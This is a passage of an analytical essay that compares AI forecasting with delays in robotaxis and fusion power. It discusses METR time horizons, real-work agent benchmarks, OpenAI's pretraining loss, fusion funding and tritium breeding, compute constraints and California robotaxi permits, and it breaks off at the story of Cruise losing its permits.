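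Retrying works only if the system can undo a step and the next attempt has a fresh chance of success. Neither is true of a car that has just pulled out in front of a lorry. Mistakes in software are much easier to undo, but repeated attempts are far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks. This agent could solve at most about two-thirds, because trying again doesn't help a model that misunderstands a problem in the same way every time.

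### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster.

To calculate it, METR gives a model many tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with answers that a program can check. It runs each task several times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

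chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. The time horizon has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

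A 50% success rate is far below what a robotaxi needs, and a model's time horizon is much shorter at stricter standards. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

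We can still use the formula to estimate the 99% horizon roughly. If the 80% horizon is 1.1 hours, β is about 0.58 and the 99% horizon is about 16 seconds. But occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours. With those figures, the 99% horizon is over four minutes, about 16 times longer. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, but both versions are far shorter than a day's work.

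The rate of improvement matters as much as the starting point. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels. If the 99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from February 2026, when METR measured Opus 4.6, it would reach eight hours between early 2028 and mid-2029. Models would then succeed at eight-hour tasks 99% of the time only a few years after they first succeeded half the time, probably a little faster than Tesla gained its nines. These estimates apply to tidy tasks with checkable answers and assume that the trend continues.

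Statisticians have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

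### AI agents on real work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and nobody writes out all the requirements. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to capture this in its FrontierCode benchmark. The benchmark tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI model's changes, which is stricter than testing whether the code runs (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

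The harder second version came out in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning real work on their own projects into tests. A solution that misses any blocking requirement scores zero, however good the rest is, while meeting other requirements adds points. A model may have to find every instance of a bug when the instructions mention only one, or follow the project's conventions without being told to.

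Claude Opus 5.5 did best at the launch, with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are weighted, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes. A perfect score is also a demanding standard for people. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution that Cognition's developers settled on differs from the change the project originally accepted, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole in the accepted version.

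AI companies have begun to publish figures on agents in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents perform on work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Success rates vary widely around the 46% average, so a manager would have good reason to hand over the training-run checks and keep the complex coding.

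Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue against forecasts that rely on METR's trend. Naam finds that the 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores for September 2026, 26.7 hours, is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI. OpenAI's agents would then have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on real work. The same method gives about nine minutes for Google.

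Naam is right that people shouldn't read benchmark horizons as a description of real jobs, but the factor of 133 combines the gap between tidy and messy tasks with the gap between METR's measurements and an extrapolation from other benchmarks. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. At 80%, it would be nearer two and a half hours if the ratio for Opus 4.6 still holds, which would reduce the factor to about 12. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

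Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, and none met the standard for an employee. But AI had failed every task in an earlier trial that Epoch's Anson Ho ran on his own job.

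### Why a fallible assistant can still be useful

An AI model that meets 65% of the standard for a job can still save time if a person checks its work, though an employee at that level might be fired. Robotaxis are very different, because a car that is almost safe enough can't be sold as driverless. The maker has to sell it as a driver-assistance system, and someone still has to spend the journey behind the wheel.

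Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours. An AI agent tries it first and succeeds with probability *p*. The person then spends *c* hours checking the result and, if the agent failed, does the task from scratch. The person's expected time is c + (1 − p) × T, so using the agent saves time whenever *c* is less than p × T. For a three-hour task, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves time if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. If checking takes half an hour, the person's average time falls from three hours to 2.1.

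In a car with driver assistance, the person has to watch the road for the whole trip, so *c* equals *T* and reliability below 100% saves no time. Many people buy these systems anyway because they make driving less tiring. Remote assistance makes *c* small for a robotaxi because the person looks only when the car alerts them.

People checking an agent's work miss some errors, and the calculation changes quickly when those errors do serious harm. Suppose the person in the three-hour example overlooks 5% of the agent's failures, so that 2.7% of tasks end with a bad result. The agent still saves time if each bad result takes less than about 36 hours to fix. A broken web page usually takes much less time than that, but a leak of customers' personal data, Karpathy's example, can do far more harm than the loss of 36 hours.

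Faster models help even when people stay involved at every step. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This was a pilot with a single task that suits AI unusually well, because the result is easy to check by timing the program.

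### Which work shares driving's problem

The table roughly rates some kinds of work by how easily someone can check the result and what happens if an error gets through.

| Work | Checking the result | Cost of an error that gets through | Need for many nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in a formal language | A program does it | Small | Very low |
| Making existing code faster | Tests and a stopwatch | Usually small | Low |
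| Ordinary changes to software | Tests, then a maintainer reads it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code that protects money or personal data | Hard, since tests catch only known kinds of fault | Very large | High |
| Choosing what to research | Slow, often months | Wasted time and money | Low |
| Driving a taxi | No time to check | Injury or death | Very high |

In much of the work where AI has improved fastest, mistakes can be caught or undone, so the robotaxi delays are weak evidence about that work. They are better evidence about security-critical code, or about agents that take irreversible actions on live systems. Companies could respond as Waymo did, by limiting where an agent can act and having it ask a person when it is unsure. They would then have useful agents well before fully independent ones.

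People who doubt that AGI is close reply that the tasks at the top of the table are easy for a reason that doesn't extend to the rest. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Code and mathematics provide one, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to transform society slowly, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

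The reply is a serious objection to short AGI forecasts, but it describes a different difficulty from the one that delayed robotaxis. The cars succeeded almost every time and developers had to remove the last failures, whereas the models in METR's test never succeeded. Research ideas also don't need near-perfect reliability, because most of a good scientist's ideas fail, and a bad one does no harm if a colleague rejects it.

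When a model rarely succeeds, checking its work can still take too much time. Suppose one in 50 of its research ideas is good and an expert needs 20 minutes to judge each. The expert spends nearly 17 hours on average to find one good idea, and might have had a better one in that time. If one in five is good, it takes an hour and 40 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so models may soon succeed often enough to be useful. But METR has much less data on these tasks than on code, and no doubling time for them that a forecaster could extrapolate.

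## The pace of experiments in fusion and in AI

People correct mistakes fastest when their experiments are short. A fusion researcher may wait ten years for a machine that can test an assumption, while an AI researcher can often test one within days and seldom waits more than a few months. This is the best reason to expect AI dates to slip less than fusion dates did. But AI also depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres, which take years to build.

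### Seven steps to a fusion power plant

A commercial fusion plant has to do seven things, and most are hard to test until the earlier ones work. It must hold a hot, dense plasma together (confinement), get more energy out of the plasma than the heating puts in (gain), and keep this up for months rather than seconds (sustained burn). Its inner walls must survive fast neutrons. It must make its own tritium, produce net electricity and sell it at a price people will pay.

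| Step | Best result so far | Machines that test it | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Tokamaks routinely pass 50 million degrees | TFTR in the US, JET in England, JT-60 in Japan | 5 to 7 years each |
| Gain | 8.6 megajoules at NIF in April 2025, about four times the laser energy | NIF, then SPARC | 12 years for NIF, over 5 so far for SPARC |
| Sustained burn | 6 seconds at JET, at a third of the heating power | ITER, designed to run for 1,000 seconds | 28 years from agreement to planned start |
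| Surviving neutrons | No test at a plant's intensity | None running | – |
| Breeding tritium | No full-scale test | None running | – |
| Net electricity | None | The first power plants | – |
| Competitive cost | None | Many power plants | – |

In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), the physicist John Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser, estimates how far JET's result was from a power plant. The plasma received 35 megawatts of heating and released 11.6 megawatts of fusion power. Neutrons carried 80% of the fusion power, and a plant could turn at most half of that into electricity. Charged helium nuclei carried the rest, and a plant might convert 90% of it. That would have produced 11.6 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 7 megawatts of electricity. The machine drew about 500 megawatts, roughly 70 times as much.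 Part of that gap is easy to close, because JET's copper magnets wasted a lot of power and newer tokamaks have superconducting ones.

Laser fusion has further to go. When Holdren last looked, each of NIF's fuel pellets cost around $10,000. A plant firing ten times a second would use 864,000 pellets a day, costing $8.6 billion at that price. If it produced one gigawatt and sold its electricity at $100 a megawatt-hour, it would earn $2.4 million a day. Holdren thinks pellets would have to cost no more than a few cents each.

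In any plant that burns deuterium and tritium, neutrons weaken most structural materials and make steel and other metals intensely radioactive. The operator may therefore have to replace parts often, in places where people can't work. Engineers can't test materials for this quickly, because showing that a wall will last five years requires exposing samples to something like five years' worth of neutrons, and no machine yet supplies neutrons at a plant's intensity.

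### Making 160 kilograms of tritium a year

Tritium shows how much a plant must get right at once. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a plant delivering one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms a year. The figure follows from the energy of a single reaction, if the plant turns 35% of its heat into electricity:

- One reaction releases 17.59 million electronvolts, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, and uses up a tritium nucleus weighing 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms.
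- A kilogram of tritium therefore releases about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ joules.
- One gigawatt of electricity takes 1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.86 gigawatts of heat, or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules a year.
- 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 160 kilograms.

A fusion plant would burn about 440 grams of tritium a day. Tritium hardly exists in nature because half of any stock decays in 12.3 years, and today's supply, which comes from fission reactors, is a small fraction of what one plant would need. The plant therefore has to make its own by surrounding its plasma with lithium, which releases tritium when a neutron hits it.

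Each reaction burns one tritium nucleus and produces one neutron, which leaves almost no margin. Rafelski and Steinmetz say a plant must make at least 1.05 new tritium nuclei per neutron to cover decay and losses. But some neutrons hit the steel or escape through gaps, so the lithium layer also needs reactions that release extra neutrons. A plant that made only 0.95 tritium nuclei per neutron would produce 152 kilograms a year when it needed 168, and would have nowhere to buy the other 16.

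Rafelski and Steinmetz think that capturing the neutrons' energy while breeding tritium may be harder than scaling up today's experimental machines. They prefer other fuels, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Holdren agrees that the problem is serious but doubts that early plants can avoid it, because every other fuel needs far more extreme conditions.

### A forecast that depended on Congress

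Many fusion researchers blame the long delay on a lack of funding. Paz-Soldan describes funding as "sub-critical" for much of the field's history and says it roughly followed the price of oil. Budgets surged during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed after prices fell in the 1980s. The physicist Robert Conn took a similar view in *Reflections on Fusion's History* (1999), arguing that outside events caused every major rise and fall in support, and that scientific results had never been enough to produce a lasting rise.

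The best evidence for the funding explanation is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the US government's energy research agency. It gave five schedules, called Logics, because its planners did not control how much funding they would get.

| Schedule | How the work would proceed | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level of effort | A fixed budget for basic understanding | Might never exist |
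| Logic II, moderately expanding | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century |
| Logic III, aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Many problems tackled in parallel | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V, maximum effort | Every reasonable request met immediately | Around 1990 |

Even with as much money as they could usefully spend, the planners expected to need about 14 years, because they had to build several machines in turn. For example, a programme that needed four machines, each taking eight years to build and four more to give its main results, would take 48 years if it waited for each machine's results before starting the next. It would take only 36 if engineers started each machine as soon as the previous one switched on, but they would have to design it without knowing the previous one's results. The planners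 recognised this trade-off and wrote that their programme could set earlier dates for the same money if it accepted more risk.

The cost up to the first demonstration reactor was estimated at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $750 million a year under Logic III. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a $20 billion, 20-year effort, but the government never carried it out. By 1997 the annual budget was $225 million, or about $90 million in 1978 dollars. At that rate, spending $15 billion would take more than 160 years, so the programme was on something like Logic I.

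The 1998 date was conditional on Congress funding Logic III, so anyone who promised fusion by the end of the century without that condition was also predicting that Congress would fund it. Suppose a planner gave Logic III a 20% chance of being funded and, if funded, a 60% chance of succeeding on time. The chance of a reactor by 1998 would then have been about 12%.

The same thing happened in the 1990s. A panel in 1990 recommended aiming for a demonstration plant in 2025, with the budget roughly doubling to $620 million by 1996. According to the American Institute of Physics, a later panel chaired by Holdren found that goal reasonable if the money was available, along with commercial plants by about 2040. Congress then gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested for 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences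 Program*. Holdren now says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is hardly neutral. He thinks magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a tokamak it cancelled around 1990, but nobody can check that.

Fusion was not neglected in every sense. Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus* that for decades nuclear research received more public money than any other kind of energy research in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their figures combine fission and fusion, though, and a field can get more money than its rivals and still not have enough to build its next machine.

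### Funded projects were late too

NIF and ITER are better tests of the funding explanation, because governments paid for both. The US nuclear weapons programme supported NIF. In 2004 Dean expected it to reach ignition around 2010, but it took until 2022. The European Union alone set aside €5.6 billion for ITER in its 2021–2027 budget, according to Dering and colleagues. ITER's planned date of first operation still slipped by 18 years between 2006 and 2024.

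If Congress had funded Logic III in full and the work had slipped by a ratio of 2, as ITER's has so far, the 22-year plan would have taken 44 years and produced a demonstration reactor in about 2020. With NIF's ratio of 4, the reactor would arrive in 2064. Lack of money may well be why no demonstration reactor exists today, but it can't explain why funded projects took at least twice as long as planned.

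### How slowly fusion may get cheaper

The last step, reaching a competitive cost, may take longest. Technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. The experience rate is the percentage fall in cost each time cumulative capacity doubles. Studies of fusion's future cost have mostly assumed a rate of 8 to 20%, but Tang et al. of ETH Zurich concluded in *Nature Energy* in 2026 that 2 to 8% is more likely.

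No fusion plants exist to measure, so Tang et al. compared fusion's characteristics with those of technologies whose costs we know. Costs tend to fall slowly for technologies that are large, complex and adapted to each site, because companies make few of them and each one differs from the last. They found that magnetic and laser fusion plants would be very large and extraordinarily complex, and would need moderate customisation.

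If the experience rate is *r*, the number of doublings needed to halve the cost is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − r).

| Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Plants needed, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (low end for fusion) | 34 | More than 17 billion |
| 8% (high end for fusion) | 8.3 | About 320 |
| 20% (top of the usual assumption) | 3.1 | About 9 |
| 23% (solar panels) | 2.7 | About 6 |

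If the cost of a fusion plant fell by 2% each time the number built doubled, it would never halve in practice. If it fell by 8%, companies would have to build about 320 plants to halve it. At one gigawatt each, those plants would supply around a tenth of the world's electricity. Early customers would have to pay high prices for a long time.

Published cost estimates are much more optimistic. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collects 56 cost studies. For magnetic fusion, the average estimated construction cost is $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. Ten plants are 3.3 doublings, so those averages imply an experience rate of about 20%, meaning that costs fall by about 20% with each doubling. At 8%, the tenth plant would still cost about $9,500 per kilowatt, and at 2% about $11,800. The paper's simulated electricity costs for mature plants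 imply learning rates above 30%. Fission's learning rate has been 2 to 15% in some countries, and in others its costs have risen.

The range from Tang et al. is a prediction by analogy, and a small fusion machine that factories could mass-produce might do better. Their result is also of little use for predicting when the first plant will run. It mainly affects how long fusion would take to spread, which could be decades even after someone met the dates in the headlines.

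### How long an AI experiment takes

AI researchers test most ideas on small models, which train in hours or days, and use the successful ones in a much larger training run. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. gw estimates that OpenAI took five to six months to go from one large model to the next in 2026. At that pace, a company could train more than 55 generations of models in the 28 years between the ITER agreement and the reactor's planned start.

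New products come out even more often, because companies keep improving a model after its first large training run. Epoch AI lists eight models that successively raised the record on its capabilities index between April 2025 and March 2026, at intervals of three weeks to two months.

Short experiments don't guarantee quick answers. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before 2026, though it had time for several large runs and could watch its rivals' progress. Still, that delay is much shorter than ITER's, whose first operation slipped by nine years in the 2024 schedule alone.

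The experiments have also quickly grown larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and their cost about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if the largest run costs $100 million, the largest one five years later would cost about $8 billion. Only a few companies could pay that, and none could keep up the trend for another decade.

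### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, an unusually direct measure of how fast its experiments have been producing results, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI developers adopt the measure as a shared standard. He argues that most of what AI models can do comes from one simple process, training them to predict a very large body of text.

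Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of its own computer code.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of the figures. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, the 0.76 model gave it 47%, and a model at 0.70 would give it 50%. Most of this small-looking improvement has to come from the hard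 tokens, because models could already predict the easy ones well in 2022.

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted a line with one bend to the results of OpenAI's models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because gains from scale normally shrink. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 10%. The first cuts it from 0.90 to 0.81 and the next to 0.73, so each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and lowers the loss by a little less.

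The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to gw, the bend matches a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had much more computing power than it had used for its earlier models. On this view, one company fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of improvements and trained a few larger models in quick succession. The critic accepts that this may be wrong but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

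The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. Someone who thinks OpenAI was catching up should probably average the slow years and the fast months. The two fitted rates give an average fall of about 0.047 a year from November 2022 to November 2026, and at that rate the same step would take about 15 months. The averaged rate is still twice the earlier one, so the catch-up explanation removes most of the acceleration but doesn't show that pretraining has stalled. Raschka (2026) drew that narrower conclusion from the same chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

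The data come from one company and one kind of text, so they can't show whether its rivals sped up too. Other measures are mixed. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of capability sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress on a fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks, was steady throughout. On that measure, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies may have trained them less for such conditions.

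### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now do a growing share of the work of making better AI models, which could speed up AI progress. Fusion and robotaxis couldn't speed up in this way, because a tokamak can't help build the next one and robotaxis don't write their own software. Fusion might still benefit from AI, since its developers have started to use it in reactor design.

Existing measurements cover particular tasks. In METR's pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours for a result that took eight hours with an older model, making them about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. No one has published a reliable figure for how much faster a whole AI company now works, and the task figures exaggerate that speedup because much of a company's work isn't like those tasks.

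A standard formula shows by how much. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If tasks like METR's make up half of a research project and AI speeds them up 1.8 times, the whole project goes about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. A much larger speed-up would require AI to shorten the other half as well, including the time spent deciding what to try and waiting for results.

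Waiting for results is the hardest part to shorten, because experiments need computing power. If a company keeps 50,000 chips for experiments and each idea takes 1,000 chips for a week to test, it can test 50 ideas a week. Using AI agents to write the code for 500 ideas a week won't increase that number, though the agents could improve the quality of the 50 that the company tests. They could also find ways to test ideas on smaller models, if the results still hold on large ones.

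Agents can also get more out of the available computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency rather than more computing power. An improvement that lets a model reach the same loss with half the computation helps pretraining as much as a second data centre would, without any construction. Fusion engineers have no equivalent, although the stronger magnets that make SPARC smaller than ITER come close.

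Pretraining is also well suited to automation because its results are easy to judge. An agent can change the training method, train a small model and read off the loss the same day. There is no comparable measure of whether a research direction is good, or whether a model that behaved well in testing also behaves well in use. AI could therefore improve pretraining much faster than it improves the choice of what to train models for, and progress on real jobs may depend more on that choice.

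Two predictions would help separate the explanations for OpenAI's record. If AI was speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling quickly through 2027, and other companies should see something similar. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, but that wording is too weak to score.

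### Chips, electricity and money

AI companies can write new algorithms in days, but the hardware that runs them takes much longer to build and install. Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI hardware on LessWrong, expects a system that the chip-maker Nvidia announced for 2027 to be only partly installed in 2028 and mostly installed in 2029, a lag he considers normal. On that schedule, a forecaster who assumes the new chips will be in use by their announced date would be about two years early.

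Getting electricity can take even longer. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as a large power station produces, and the company has to wait for a grid connection or build its own supply. Some companies have installed gas turbines on site to avoid the wait, but the factories that make large turbines also have a backlog of orders.

All of this depends on investors, as fusion once depended on Congress. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. Companies that pay for data centres out of profits can keep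 building when share prices fall, but others find it harder to borrow or sell new shares.

Unlike fusion researchers, AI companies have paying customers, but they still spend more than they earn. A forecast that assumes their spending will keep growing is conditional, as Logic III was. Anyone who gives a date for AGI on that assumption should also say how likely that growth is. If investors cut back, the forecaster could be right about the technology and still get the date wrong.

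| Part of AI progress | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|
| Testing an idea on a small model | Hours to days |
| Training one of the largest models | 3 to 4 months |
| Learning whether a research direction was worthwhile | Months to years |
| Building a large data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| Installing most of a new chip generation | About 2 years after the announced date |
| Building a chip factory | 3 to 5 years |
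| Building a large power station | 3 to 10 years |

The projects in the last few rows take about as long to build as fusion projects, but they are much less risky. Engineers have built many chip factories and power stations, so they know the next one will work. Unlike a half-finished tokamak, which can't hold a plasma, a half-finished data centre can already train models. Construction delays would therefore slow AI gradually, and better algorithms could make up for some of them.

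Even so, shortages of chips, electricity or money could produce delays as large as those in the older records. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs 100 times today's computing power. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, that takes about three years. If shortages cut the growth to twofold a year, it takes 6.6 years, and the forecast has a slippage ratio of 2.2.

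## Permits, liability and public consent

Regulators can delay a technology even after it works, whereas shortages of chips or money delay it while engineers are still building it. If regulators caused the robotaxi and fusion delays, AI forecasters should pay most attention to how governments will treat AI. If permits only began to matter once the machines worked, the missed dates need an engineering explanation. One test is whether any finished machines had to wait for permission.

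### California's two permits

A company needs permission from two agencies to run a robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. As Travel Tomorrow explains, the company must get the DMV's permit first and keep it in good standing. The DMV can therefore shut down a service that the CPUC has approved.

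A CPUC resolution on Waymo describes two kinds of passenger permit. A company with a pilot permit can't charge fares or let strangers share a car, while a deployment permit allows both. Each kind comes with or without a safety driver, making four permits in all. Most of the dates below come from the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a list of its decisions.

| Date | What the CPUC allowed |
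|---|---|
| 2018 | Free rides, under new pilot rules |
| November 2020 | Paid rides, under new deployment rules |
| June 2021 | Cruise gives free rides with no driver |
| February 2022 | Cruise and Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver |
| June 2022 | Cruise charges for rides with no driver, at night |
| November 2022 | Waymo gives free rides with no driver |
| August 2023 | Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour |
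| August 2026 | Waymo expands in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and adds Sacramento and San Diego |

The CPUC's June 2022 permit let Cruise run 30 cars on selected streets between 10pm and 6am, at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Those limits probably reflect both the agency's caution and a car that wasn't ready for daytime traffic.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and could charge for them in San Francisco 34 months later. California's permits can't have delayed it by more than those 34 months, and the delay was probably much shorter, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than suburban ones. Waymo held the permit for free driverless rides for only the last nine months of that period. In 2012, Sergey Brin promised self-driving cars within five years. The Phoenix service opened three years after that deadline,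 so he would have missed it even without any wait in California.

The CPUC let the companies expand without first requiring them to prove their cars were safe. In August 2023 it approved the San Francisco expansion by three votes to one after six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). City officials had repeatedly asked it to go slower. In the CPUC's announcement, Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

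By 2026 permits had become a constraint on robotaxis. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (R Street Institute, 2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting slow but welcomes the CPUC's recent progress. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the latest approval in mid-August. Waymo began opening service in San Diego in September, so it was probably waiting for the permit.

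Regulators can also take permission back. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's motorways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, but the DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company tried to fix the problem. The restriction will last until Waymo fixes it, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

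The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It is hard to say whether this delay is regulatory or technical. The DMV imposed it because of a fault in the driving, and Waymo thought the fault serious enough to stop freeway rides in states that hadn't asked it to.

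Fines matter much less to robotaxi operators than limits on their permits. Under a California law passed in 2026, cities can fine an operator up to $10,000 when its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and from 2028 companies must provide more support staff, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). If the average fare is $20, Waymo takes in $10,000 in California about every 14 minutes. A motorway ban costs it far more because it makes many longer trips too slow to sell.

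Opponents can also go to court. In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued over new California rules that let companies apply to run driverless heavy lorries (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Days later, the DMV issued the first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The lawsuit hasn't stopped the tests, but a court could still strike down the rules that allow them.

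### How Cruise lost its permits

General Motors' Cruise lost its driverless permits less than eleven weeks after the CPUC let it expand. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on, according to InsideEVs.

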